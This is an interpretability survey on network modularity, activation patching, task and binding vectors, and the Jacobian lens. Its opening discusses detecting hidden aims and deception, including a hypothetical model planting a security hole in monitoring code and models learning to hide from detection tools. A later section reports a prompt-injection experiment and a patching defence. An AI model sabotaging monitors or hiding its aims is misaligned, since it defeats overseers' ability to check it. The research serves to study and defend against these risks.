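Explaining a behaviour takes more work. Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a serious security hole in important monitoring code. Its developers would need to know whether the model was confused or acting deliberately. A plausible description wouldn't settle that, so they would need to rule out other explanations, but only for this one act.

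Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar for a case in which a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum and Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. They referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the claim that the model had worked out the answer in advance, showing that it drew more on its own earlier answer than on the calculator's.

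Ruling out hidden behaviours is much harder. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a secret aim, and a tool reveals such an aim 21% of the time, which was the oracle's success rate on secret words. Suppose also that it never raises a false alarm. If it finds something, the question is settled. If it finds nothing, the chance of a secret aim is still

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.79}{0.10 \times 0.79 + 0.90} \approx 8\%$$

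With a tool that catches 99% of secret aims, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. But researchers can measure that rate only on secrets they know about, usually ones they planted themselves, and a model's real secrets may be harder to find. The rate could also fall as the tool is used. A commenter on Gao's post argues that training or selecting models to satisfy a tool encourages models that hide things from it.

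Full understanding would in principle solve this problem, which is the best reason to keep pursuing it. However, another commenter points out that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure in the network invalidates the answer. If researchers in the ambitious programme accept less than certainty, their work starts to look like a more thorough version of the pragmatic programme.

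Neither programme can currently rule out a hidden aim in a frontier model. Nanda sees proving the absence of deception as only one narrow use of interpretability, and he expects interpretability to work alongside other safety methods. Whether that is good enough depends on how reliable the other methods are, whether they fail in the same cases, and how much of a network researchers must search. If networks divide into modules with narrow connections, they might need to examine only the few parts that can influence a dangerous action.

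## Do trained networks divide into modules?

Ruthenis's case for studying interfaces depends on networks having specialised modules. A commenter on *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* doubted that working software needs modules, citing a function in the MySQL database that runs in the inner loop of almost every query that reads data. The function is more than 1,500 lines long, refers to hundreds of variables, and probably works correctly. The commenter thinks 20 years of optimisation made it this way, because reusing an existing variable is usually the easiest way to get something done. By the same reasoning, a neuron in a network should connect to any other neuron that provides useful information, unless the architecture prevents it.

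Another commenter replied that 1,500 lines are a small part of the whole program, which may still be modular. Comments in the code also divide the function into five phases, and dividing it at random lines would be clearly worse. Each condition in the function uses only about four to eight terms, whereas truly non-modular code would use a large share of the variables at once.

The phases are weak evidence about neural networks, because people wrote those comments to help other people, whereas training doesn't optimize for readability. The point about conditions applies better to networks, since researchers can measure how much of the available information each part uses. But the second commenter also thought that nobody had a good definition of a program's natural parts, and the two commenters may have meant different things by "modular".

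### Connections and functions

A module can be defined by its connections, as a group of neurons with strong links to each other and weak links to other groups. It can also be defined by its function, as a part that has its own job and can be changed without affecting anything else. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that modularity in graph theory, which concerns connections, differs in important ways from what engineers mean by the word.

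A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows the difference. Suppose its hidden neurons compute

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

and its outputs are

$$y_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2) = x_1, \qquad y_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 - h_2) = x_2$$

The network does two separate jobs, since $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$ and $y_2$ only on $x_2$. But every input connects to both hidden neurons, both hidden neurons connect to every output, and the links within each layer are equally strong. If you put $x_1$, $h_1$ and $y_1$ in one group and the rest in another, half of the total link strength runs between the groups. Deleting $h_1$ damages both outputs. The jobs are separate only along the directions $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$, which no method that sorts whole neurons into groups can find.

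The opposite can happen too. Suppose a system averages the outputs of two identical copies of a network. The copies have no connections to each other, so they are perfect modules by the first definition, but neither performs a distinct function.

Masking is one way to test for separate functions. *Break It Down* (2023) trains a network on a task that combines two rules, such as whether one shape is inside another and whether two shapes touch. It then searches for a subset of the weights that still applies the "inside" rule when all the other weights are set to zero. If the network handles the rules separately, this subset should pass a test of "inside" and fail a test of "contact". However, the search is a form of training, so it might assemble a part that the original network never used. The flexible maps in causal abstraction have the same weakness. In both cases, it helps to run the search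 on an untrained network as a control.

### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) ran the fullest test of the connection-based definition in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They used graph clustering to divide image classifiers into groups of neurons, usually 12, and measured roughly what share of the link strength crossed between groups. A low share alone is weak evidence, because a few large weights among many small ones will create clusters by chance, so they also clustered copies of the networks with the weights shuffled within each layer and compared the results.

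Trained networks often divide into groups more cleanly than their shuffled versions, though the difference is modest. In one set of small networks that recognise handwritten digits, about 67% of the link strength crossed between ten groups, compared with 74% after shuffling. The researchers had trained these networks with dropout and then pruned them by deleting the weakest 90% of their weights. Six larger networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, divided more cleanly than nearly all of their shuffled versions. Medium-sized networks trained on a simpler set of photographs usually did not, unless the researchers used both dropout and pruning.

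*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, found that five of ten networks trained on those simpler photographs were less clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled versions. It described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version the digits always matched, and the network had to name the digit. In the other the digits were chosen independently, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. Processing the two halves separately helps with the second task, and networks trained on it were indeed more clusterable relative to their shuffled versions. Separate subtasks in the data can evidently affect the structure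 of the weights. But all these networks classified images, and most were tiny.

### Experts in language models

Many recent language models appear to have built-in modules. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. One might hope that some experts specialize in subjects such as medicine or programming.

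Standard training doesn't divide a network into modules by subject. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model with 128 experts per layer and found that its experts specialise in low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, such as physics or history, scores on questions about that subject fell by about 10 percentage points. When they kept only an eighth, scores fell by about 15 points.

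Specialisation by subject does exist, but at a finer level. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied individual neurons in six models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. They scored neuron $i$ in expert $e$ by the size of its contributions to the layer's output over all the tokens $t$ in a set of texts:

$$I_i^e = \Big(\sum_t \big[p^e(t)\, a_i^e(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2} \lVert w_i^e \rVert$$

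Here $p^e(t)$ is the weight the router gives the expert, $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation, and $w_i^e$ is the vector the neuron adds to the output. The researchers then selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each subject. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58–74% of their top neurons, while samples on different subjects shared 15–24%. Randomly selected sets of the same size would share about 6% of their neurons.

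These neurons are spread across experts that also serve other subjects. For each subject, 13–23% of the experts held an unusually large share of the neurons selected only for that subject. Together, these experts held 66–83% of those neurons. This explains how experts can be partly specialized in a subject and still fail as modules when researchers try to use only a few of them.

The subjects also share many neurons. On average, only 28–40% of a subject's top neurons were exclusive to it, and the rest were also top neurons for at least one other subject. Some of the apparent specialisation is for the format of the text rather than its subject. Multiple-choice questions and free-form answers on the same kind of content shared only about 35% of their top neurons, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. A group of neurons identified as "medical" may therefore partly reflect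 the format of medical exams.

Zhou and colleagues also followed three families of models through training. The ranking of neurons by importance kept changing during pretraining, when a model learns from general text, even when the ranking of experts looked stable. The neuron ranking barely changed between stages of later training, when developers turn the model into an assistant, with correlations of 0.997 or more. If modules exist at this level, a map of them made after pretraining might still be useful for the finished assistant.

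### Arithmetic by many small rules

A network could have specialised parts and still be hard to understand if each part is disorganised inside. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the method that four language models use to answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Their main example was Llama 3 8B, which represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token.

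Activation patching revealed a circuit that reproduced 96% of the model's performance on these prompts. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. The MLP layers at that position then produce the answer, starting from about the middle of the network. The circuit needs only about 200 neurons in each of these 16 layers, or 1.5% of the total.

Each of these neurons follows a simple rule. One is strongly active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range. If another neuron raised the logits of numbers ending in 8, the two together would raise 158, 168 and 178 the most, and a third neuron with a narrower range could single out 158. The process never carries or borrows a digit. Nikankin and colleagues call it a "bag of heuristics" because the rules contribute independently and in no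 particular order.

An automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to a type of rule that the researchers had defined. The researchers then switched off all the neurons of one type at a time to test whether the rules matter. Accuracy fell from 95% to about 66% on average on prompts where the rule applied, and less on other prompts. The model could still answer many of the affected prompts because several unrelated rules support each answer. The researchers also examined checkpoints from much of the training of another model, Pythia-6.9B. At each checkpoint, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so the rules don't seem to have replaced an earlier, tidier algorithm.

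This is evidence against there being a short program inside the network. A description such as "it subtracts" would match most of the model's answers but would not predict which problems it gets wrong, because the description is wrong about how the model reaches its answers.

The arithmetic circuit is less clearly evidence against modules. From outside, it looks rather like one, with a small set of neurons that receives its information through a few attention heads. That fits Ruthenis's picture of learned heuristics. But the experiments used only arithmetic prompts, so they don't show what else these neurons do. Even the four operations aren't cleanly separate, since only about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

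### Layers that repair and correct each other

The functional definition suggests testing a part of the network by removing it and seeing what stops working. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed why this test can mislead. They used a seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla and about 1,200 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a player is known for. For each layer, they measured how much it directly added to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

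Removing a layer usually lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. If later layers only used what the removed layer had produced, the drop should have been at least as large as that contribution. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. For example, if a layer directly adds 2.0 to the logit, removing it might lower the logit by only 0.6.

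This happens in two ways. A later attention layer raises the answer's score more than it normally would, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Some late MLP layers also normally lower the top answer's score, and they lower it less when the score reaching them is smaller. Dropout is the suspected cause in GPT-2 small, but it can't be the cause here because the Chinchilla model was trained without it.

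Module boundaries drawn by removing parts would therefore leave out components that do a job in normal use. Repair also makes a job harder to locate, since a different component does it once the network is damaged.

The same experiments also give some support to modularity. Removing one attention layer hardly affected the others, apart from the one that compensated. McGrath and colleagues conclude that layers are "relatively loosely coupled", with each removal affecting only a few later layers.

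More recent work has found a tight link between neighbouring layers in ordinary use, rather than after damage. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, these vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. For two vectors of equal length, this means that the second cancels about a fifth of the first. If layers only built on what earlier layers added, the vectors should be unrelated or point in similar directions.

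Layers further apart showed no such opposition. The pattern was absent early in training and appeared gradually, so it isn't built into the architecture. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, which suggests that the next layer responds directly to the one before it. The next layer cancels the earlier contribution almost completely in some directions and increases it by about half in others.

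Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations and the next removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, single layers are poor candidates for modules, because choosing an interpretation takes at least two. The pattern was missing in GPT-2 and in Microsoft's Phi models, so a division into modules that works for GPT-2 small may not work for newer models.

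### Training networks to be modular

Researchers could train networks to have clear modules instead of searching for them. Filan and colleagues tried this by penalizing networks during training for not splitting into clusters. They tested it on very small digit classifiers, with and without pruning. The middle columns of this table give the approximate share of link strength that crosses between clusters, calculated from their figures. A lower share means a more modular network.

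| Network | As trained | After shuffling | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 84% | 95.7% |
| Pruned | 59% | 62% | 93.4% |
| With the penalty | 74% | 68% | 95.9% |
| With the penalty, then pruned | 46% | 53% | 89.6% |

Most of the improvement from pruning also appears in the shuffled networks, so it comes from sparsity alone: a network with few weights splits more easily however they are arranged. Using the penalty without pruning did not reduce accuracy, but the resulting networks were on average less clusterable than their own shuffled versions. The most modular networks used both the penalty and pruning, and lost about six percentage points of accuracy. Another method strengthens the links within randomly chosen groups before training starts. It did not reduce accuracy, and it worked for simple networks but much less well for networks designed for images.

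Brain-inspired modular training, modeled on the short connections in animal brains, gives each neuron a position in space and penalizes connections more the longer they are. It also periodically swaps the positions of neurons when this shortens their connections. Swaps don't change what the network computes, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, but they let related neurons end up close together. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) used patching to look for the neurons that detect circles in handwritten digits, for example by comparing a 3 with an 8. He reports that the method led to better and sparser circuits and a faster search than ordinary training. This was again a small digit classifier, and a circle detector is a far simpler target than what safety researchers would look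 for in a language model.

Leo Gao's team at OpenAI has also trained sparse language models, in which it found very small circuits. Each neuron has only a few connections to trace, but a weight fixed at zero stores no information, so a sparse model should need more neurons to match a dense one. Few connections also don't guarantee modules, since they can still link neurons across the whole network without forming separate groups.

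The most promising result at a larger scale is EMO, a model with 14 billion parameters, of which one billion are active on each token. Wang, Bhagia and Min reasoned that the tokens in one document usually share a subject. During training, the router therefore selects a pool of experts for each document, without subject labels, and every token in the document has to use experts from that pool. The pool size varies at random so that the model learns to work with groups of experts of different sizes.

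With a quarter of its experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on questions about a subject, and with an eighth it lost about 3. The standard model's losses were 10 and 15. The groups of experts also corresponded to subjects such as mathematics and programming. The paper says that the complete model matches a standard one trained on the same trillion tokens, which is nearly true:

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
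|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scores slightly lower on four of the five, a worthwhile trade for groups of experts that work without the others. But all its experts read from and write to the same residual stream, and every subject uses the same attention layers. Grouping by document also separates experts by topic rather than by kind of work. A planner, if the model had one, would be useful in documents of every kind, so this training would not push it into one group.

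Developers can build a particular boundary into a network. In 2018, for example, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a world-model and a controller separately. Ruthenis cites their work and thinks doing the same for an AGI would be extremely valuable but difficult. Developers would also have to keep the boundary intact, because later training both parts together could reward the controller for storing its own knowledge.

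### A test for frontier models

None of these results shows whether a frontier model with ordinary training has the kind of modules that matter for interfaces, meaning parts that each depend on the rest through comparatively little information. Clustering measures the strength of links, and studies of specialised neurons measure which neurons contribute most, but neither measures how much information a part needs from outside.

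Activation patching could measure this more directly. Suppose a structure-discovery tool proposes a module in a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Researchers would choose $k$ directions as the module's interface, leave those unchanged, and replace everything else the module reads with activations from an unrelated text. If the module's output stays the same, those $k$ directions are enough to produce it. Because the module stays in place and its output is the same, later layers have no change to compensate for.

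The result would be convincing if $k$ were around 20 for the proposed module and in the thousands for a random group of neurons of the same size. It would also have to hold on kinds of text not used to choose the directions, including texts designed to make it fail. The modules would also have to account for most of what the model does.

A failure would be harder to interpret, because even if a proposed module needed nearly all 4,096 dimensions, a different way of dividing the network might still work. Failures would be good evidence that a frontier model has no modules only if they were repeated and came from tools that reliably find the known modules in networks such as EMO.

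## Do language models pass information in a shared format?

Even if a module needs only 20 directions from the rest of its network, those directions could mean one thing in a legal question and something else in a recipe. Ruthenis's case for studying interfaces therefore depends on networks having consistent formats as well as modules. If the formats are consistent, a message copied from one context into another should keep its meaning, and it should mean the same thing to every part of the network that uses it. If messages are also built from pieces, like the orders to the sculptor, someone who knows the format should be able to write a new message.

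Activation patching can test whether a vector still carries the same information when copied into another context. Since 2023, researchers have used it to find several kinds of vector that do, though mostly on simple tasks and in models of up to about 70 billion parameters.

### Requests that move between prompts

*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025) reports the broadest of these tests, with results first released in December 2023. Variengien had previously worked on the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. For this project, he writes in a LessWrong post, he chose to "zoom out instead of zooming in" and patched whole layers instead of single heads.

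The study covers retrieval tasks, in which a model has to find one item in a text. Each prompt has a context, such as a short story, and a request, such as a question about the story. The researchers built 15 datasets, including translation, computer code and questions about stories. Within a dataset, every request makes sense for every context, so the researchers could pair them in any combination and still know the right answer.

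Suppose one prompt contains a story about Alice in London and a question about which city it is set in. Another contains a story about Bob in Paris and a question about who the main character is. The researchers copy the residual stream at the last token of the Alice prompt into the same position and layer of the Bob prompt, then let the model finish. In Pythia-2.8b, copying before layer 13 leaves the output as "Bob". Copying after layer 27 carries over the finished answer, so the model outputs "London". But copying at layers 15 and 16 makes it output "Paris".

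Paris is not the answer to either prompt, so the model can only produce it by applying the question from the Alice prompt to the story about Bob. At that depth, then, the last position holds the question but not yet the answer, and later layers use the question to search the earlier tokens. Variengien and Winsor call this effect request-patching. The post describes the layer where it works best as an "interface" between understanding the request and carrying it out.

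They tried this on 18 open models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B, keeping only tasks that a model could already do with more than 70% accuracy. That left 106 pairs of model and task. The score for each pair compares the probability of the mixed answer with the model's usual performance:

$$s = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{random}}}{p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{normal}}$ is the average probability the model gives the right answer without patching, and $p_{\text{random}}$ is what that probability would be if the model answered a random question about the same context. If these are 0.9 and 0.33, a patched probability of 0.8 scores 0.82. The score was at least 0.7 in 98 of the 106 pairs and above 0.9 in 56. The clearest failure was on an abstract pattern-copying task, where large models did not show the effect.

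The request seems to be stored by meaning rather than wording, because patching still worked when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after. But the two prompts always came from the same dataset, so the study doesn't show whether a request for a city in a story has anything in common with a request for a variable in a program.

### One message, many readers

The division is no longer clear when the model is examined more closely. Variengien and Winsor studied Pythia-2.8b in detail and found that which components retrieve the answer depends on superficial details of the input. Some attention heads help to retrieve the city only if it has a particular name, such as Cusco.

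This makes it harder to explain retrieval with one small circuit, but it fits the argument for interfaces quite well. Ruthenis expected a network's learned heuristics to differ from one another internally, even where they share a channel. The copied request also made these varied components work roughly as they normally do. Their direct effects and attention patterns in a patched run differed by less than 12% from those on an ordinary prompt that asked the same question about the same story.

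The researchers copied the entire vector without working out which part represents "city", so the experiment didn't identify a format. Variengien said in a reply to a commenter that he had not analysed the vectors. The researchers could transfer any request the model had already produced, but they couldn't read one or write one from scratch.

### Overriding a prompt injection

Copying requests between prompts already has a practical use. In a prompt injection, text hidden in the input diverts a model from its task. Variengien and Winsor inserted such text between a story and a question about its city, to make the model name a different city. They wrote one version in English, stating that the next story was located in the planted city, and another in Russian, repeating seven times that the story took place there. They then took the request vector from one trusted prompt that a person had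 checked and patched it into the untrusted prompts.

| Model | Inserted text | Accuracy before patching | Accuracy after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | None | 97% | 100% |
| Pythia-410m | English | 0% | 70.5% |
| Pythia-410m | Russian | 84% | 100% |
| Pythia-12b | None | 100% | 98% |
| Pythia-12b | English | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| Pythia-12b | Russian | 15.5% | 97.5% |

Variengien guesses that the inserted text leaves the story intact but corrupts the request, so the model looks for whatever followed a repeated phrase rather than for a city. Patching restores the original request. It doesn't require anyone to know the right answers in advance, so it could help when people can't check a model's work.

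However, every question in this test asked for the city, so one trusted vector was right for every input. The researchers also didn't compare the method with simpler defences. They tried a similar technique on cases where the planted word happened to be the right answer, to determine whether the model had found the word in the story or followed the injection, but it usually failed. These cases may matter more for safety, because the output doesn't show whether the model followed the injection.

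### Vectors that carry a task

A prompt can also convey a request through examples. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model will answer "Yellow", although the prompt contains no instruction to name colours. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether the model compresses such examples into a single vector. They ran the examples with a dummy query, such as "Plum", and saved the middle-layer activation at the final arrow. Then they ran the model on a new query with no examples and replaced the activation at its arrow with the saved one.

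Across 18 tasks and seven models, using the vector in place of the examples kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with the examples in view. With neither, accuracy was 10–20%. The vector could also override contrary examples. When the prompt's examples gave the last item of a list but the vector came from a task of giving the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time.

Reading the vectors was less successful. The researchers converted each one into the words it would make most likely if it were the model's final state. The top ten for French-to-English translation included "English" and "equivalent", but also "Mason" and "Santi". All 18 tasks were simple, with one-token answers, and the study did not explain how the model forms or uses the vectors.

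Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the components that carry this information. They gave models prompts with scrambled examples, such as words paired with the wrong antonyms. Then they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output on proper examples, and measured how much the right answer's probability rose. They kept the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the largest effects averaged over all tasks, and added up those heads' average outputs for each task $t$:

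$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Here $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$. The set had 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B, about 2% in each case.

Adding $v_t$ to the residual stream on prompts with no examples raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These are averages over six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. On 34 further tasks, the two models reached 46.1% and 74.2%. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of x, I usually", where x stands for a word, GPT-J produced the word's antonym 61% of the time with the vector and never without it.

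The vectors' effect depended on the prompt and layer they were added to. When Todd and colleagues changed the layout of the prompts, accuracy without examples averaged 40% and varied a lot between layouts. The vectors also lost most of their effect when added in late layers. They take this as a sign that the vectors trigger further computation in those layers rather than pushing directly towards an answer. Adding two vectors could make the model perform a combined task "to some extent", which is weak evidence that messages are built from parts.

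*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a task vector has formed only if the model performs nearly as well with it as with the examples, and better than with no examples. By that standard, the results are promising for Llama 2 70B but fall short for GPT-J. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that similar vectors also work in vision and multimodal models, and that small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data develop them too. It conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, the vector is more like a blended example than a coded instruction, and there may be no vocabulary of instructions for researchers to find.

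A task vector also differs from a request. Variengien copied the request from "A: Z, B: K, A: Z, B:" into "B: 3, C: E, B: 3, C:". The model answered 3, which follows B, so the copied vector apparently carried the specific instruction to look up B. A general instruction to "repeat what followed last time" would have produced E, because the second prompt ends with C. A complete format would have to distinguish messages that contain a general rule from those that include the particular item.

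### Vectors that tie names to facts

A model that reads about Alice, who lives in the French capital, and Bob, who lives in the Thai one, also has to record who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that it attaches a matching tag to each name and its country. They call the tag a binding ID, and suggest that the model simply adds it to the activation:

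$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The vector $f_E(e)$ represents a name such as Alice, $f_A(a)$ represents a country, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the tags for pair number $k$. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his.

Under this account, adding the difference $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$ should turn a tag for the first country into a tag for the second. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference by averaging over many prompts, then added it to the activation at "France" and subtracted it from the activation at "Thailand". If the tags are real, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

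In LLaMA 30B, accuracy on the original facts fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Swapping the names' tags instead of the countries' had almost the same effect. When the researchers swapped both sets, the tags matched again, and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Random vectors hardly changed accuracy. Of these experiments, swapping one set of tags came closest to writing a message from known parts, because it changed which person was paired with which country but left the names and countries alone.

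Every sufficiently large model tested in the Pythia and LLaMA families used binding IDs, and IDs from one task worked in others. On a multiple-choice task, however, the model used a different mechanism, which seems to merge the two items into a single representation at the last token of the pair. So one model can record the same kind of relation in two ways.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a small set of directions that encodes whether an item came first, second or third, and showed that changing this order information changes which items the model pairs. Feng and Steinhardt had earlier found that moving activations to other positions in the prompt made little difference. The two results are compatible if the model stores an item's order in its activation when it first reads the item, and the order stays with the activation when researchers move it.

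*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found the most important limit when it tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on ten binding tasks. Retrieval by position worked well for items near the beginning or end of the context, but the signal became diffuse and unreliable in the middle, where models relied on two other mechanisms that gave sharper signals. Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments had only two people and two countries, so no items were in the middle and the problem could not appear. Someone who used their format to read a list of 20 people would probably misread much of the list.

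### Channels between attention heads

Messages can also pass between individual heads. An earlier head computes a short vector $v$, which a matrix $W_O$ writes into the residual stream. A later head forms its query by multiplying the stream by another matrix, $W_Q$. Leaving aside rescaling, the earlier head therefore changes the later head's attention to a token with key $k$ by

$$(W_Q W_O\, v)^\top k$$

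In GPT-2 small, $v$ has 64 entries and the residual stream has 768, so a single head can use only a small part of the stream. Training fixes both matrices, so the channel between the two heads is the same for every prompt, though the numbers on it could still mean different things in different prompts.

The circuit for indirect objects contains a channel through which the S-Inhibition Heads send the Name Mover Heads information about which name and position to avoid. The Correct Letter heads in Chinchilla need only three dimensions, but those dimensions work much less well when the answers have labels other than A to D, so even a narrow channel can have a format that depends on the kind of prompt.

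### One format or many

A language model could use one global format, so that a researcher who learned how it encodes "city" could recognise the concept in a request, a fact or a plan. Or it could use many local formats, each reliable only for certain messages, layers or tasks. The difference matters mainly because of the labour. If deciphering a format takes an amount of work $D$ and reading one kind of message in a known format takes $r$, then $N$ kinds of message in $m$ formats take

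$$mD + Nr$$

With 100 kinds of message, five formats would still save most of the work. Ninety formats would be nearly as bad as having none.

The experiments support local formats, though some are fairly broad. The same small set of heads carries function vectors for dozens of tasks, and binding tags transfer between tasks. In Llama 2 70B, request-patching worked best between layers 39 and 43 on every task, while in other models the best layer depended on the task. Other results suggest narrower formats. Models use a separate mechanism for multiple-choice questions and change mechanisms in the middle of a long context, and function vectors work less reliably when the prompt's layout changes.

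This evidence lacks an obvious experiment: taking a message from one kind of channel and using it in another, for example by checking whether the part of a request that means "Alice" matches the tag on Alice's name. Variengien's post lists the connection between requests and binding tags as an open question. Another obvious experiment, comparing codes across models, is also missing. Request-patching worked in 18 models, but always with vectors from the same model, so it shows that the models divide the task in a similar way without showing that they share a code.

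Finding these vectors took less hand analysis than the 2022 circuit did. Variengien and Winsor tried every layer. At 100 patched prompts per layer, one task on the 80 layers of Llama 2 70B takes 8,000 runs, and a script can do all of them. Hendel and colleagues also searched the layers automatically, and Todd and colleagues searched the heads automatically. Binding tags took more thought because the researchers had to guess the mechanism and design an intervention for each of its predictions. The channels between heads took the most work because specialists had to trace them component by component.

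Most of the human work went into the prompts. ChatGPT helped to write the retrieval datasets, but people had to guess that the model might separate a request from its context, then build pairs of prompts that would reveal the separation. Such pairs are easy to build for cities and antonyms. The study's retrieval requests asked for one attribute at a time, and nobody has a matching set of prompts for an intention to deceive. A translator trained to describe activations removes the need to guess, but its descriptions don't include the rules behind them. The J-space, a proposed shared format for intermediate concepts in Claude models, is the main candidate for a broader format that researchers could read directly.

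## A shared format for intermediate concepts in Claude models

Requests, binding tags and function vectors each carry one kind of message. A broader format would carry any concept a model is using, so the same vector for "France" could help the model name the country's capital, language or continent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports evidence of such a format in Anthropic's Claude models.

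They started from global workspace theory, an account of the brain in which specialised processes share a small selection of information through a common hub. They expected a shared format to be useful because a model could write an intermediate result once and many later computations could read it. This reasoning is close to Ruthenis's case for studying interfaces, but they did not set out to test that case, so reading the paper as a test of it is an inference.

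### Translating activations into words

The simplest way to turn an activation into words is the logit lens. A transformer computes its logits by multiplying the final residual stream vector by a fixed matrix, $W_U$. The logit lens applies this same step to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This often works near the end of the network, but earlier layers may represent the same concept along a different direction, and then the lens returns gibberish.

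The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, approximates the remaining layers instead of skipping them. Gurnee and colleagues build it in three steps:

1. Take the residual stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and calculate how a tiny change to each of its entries would change the final vector at that position and at every later one. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian.
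2. Average the matrices over positions and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text.
3. Multiply any activation from layer $\ell$ by the average matrix, then apply the model's usual output step.

In symbols,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

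Here "norm" is the model's own rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

Averaging separates what a direction makes the model more likely to say in general from its effect in one context. Suppose a nudge along some direction raises the score of "basketball" by 0.5 in each of two prompts, but raises the score of "Chicago" by 0.4 in one and lowers it by 0.4 in the other. The average change is 0.5 for "basketball" and zero for "Chicago", so the lens associates the direction with basketball.

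One prompt's answer, "red", depends on first thinking of Mars. On this prompt, the top word in the J-lens changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" from lower to higher layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments such as "valea" below them. A third method, the tuned lens, uses a linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. It returned "red" from a little over a third of the way through the network, because a map trained to predict the answer tends to skip the intermediate steps.

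### The J-space

At each layer, the lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so with enough of these vectors you could reproduce practically any activation, and everything in the model would count as part of the format. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, in positive amounts:

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i + r, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

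The set $S$ contains at most $k$ tokens, usually no more than 25, and $r$ is the part of the activation they leave unexplained. The J-space is the set of all activations for which $r$ is zero. It works like the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, except that nobody has to train it or label its entries, because each entry belongs to a known token. Despite its name, the J-space is not a separate region of the network with its own neurons or dimensions.

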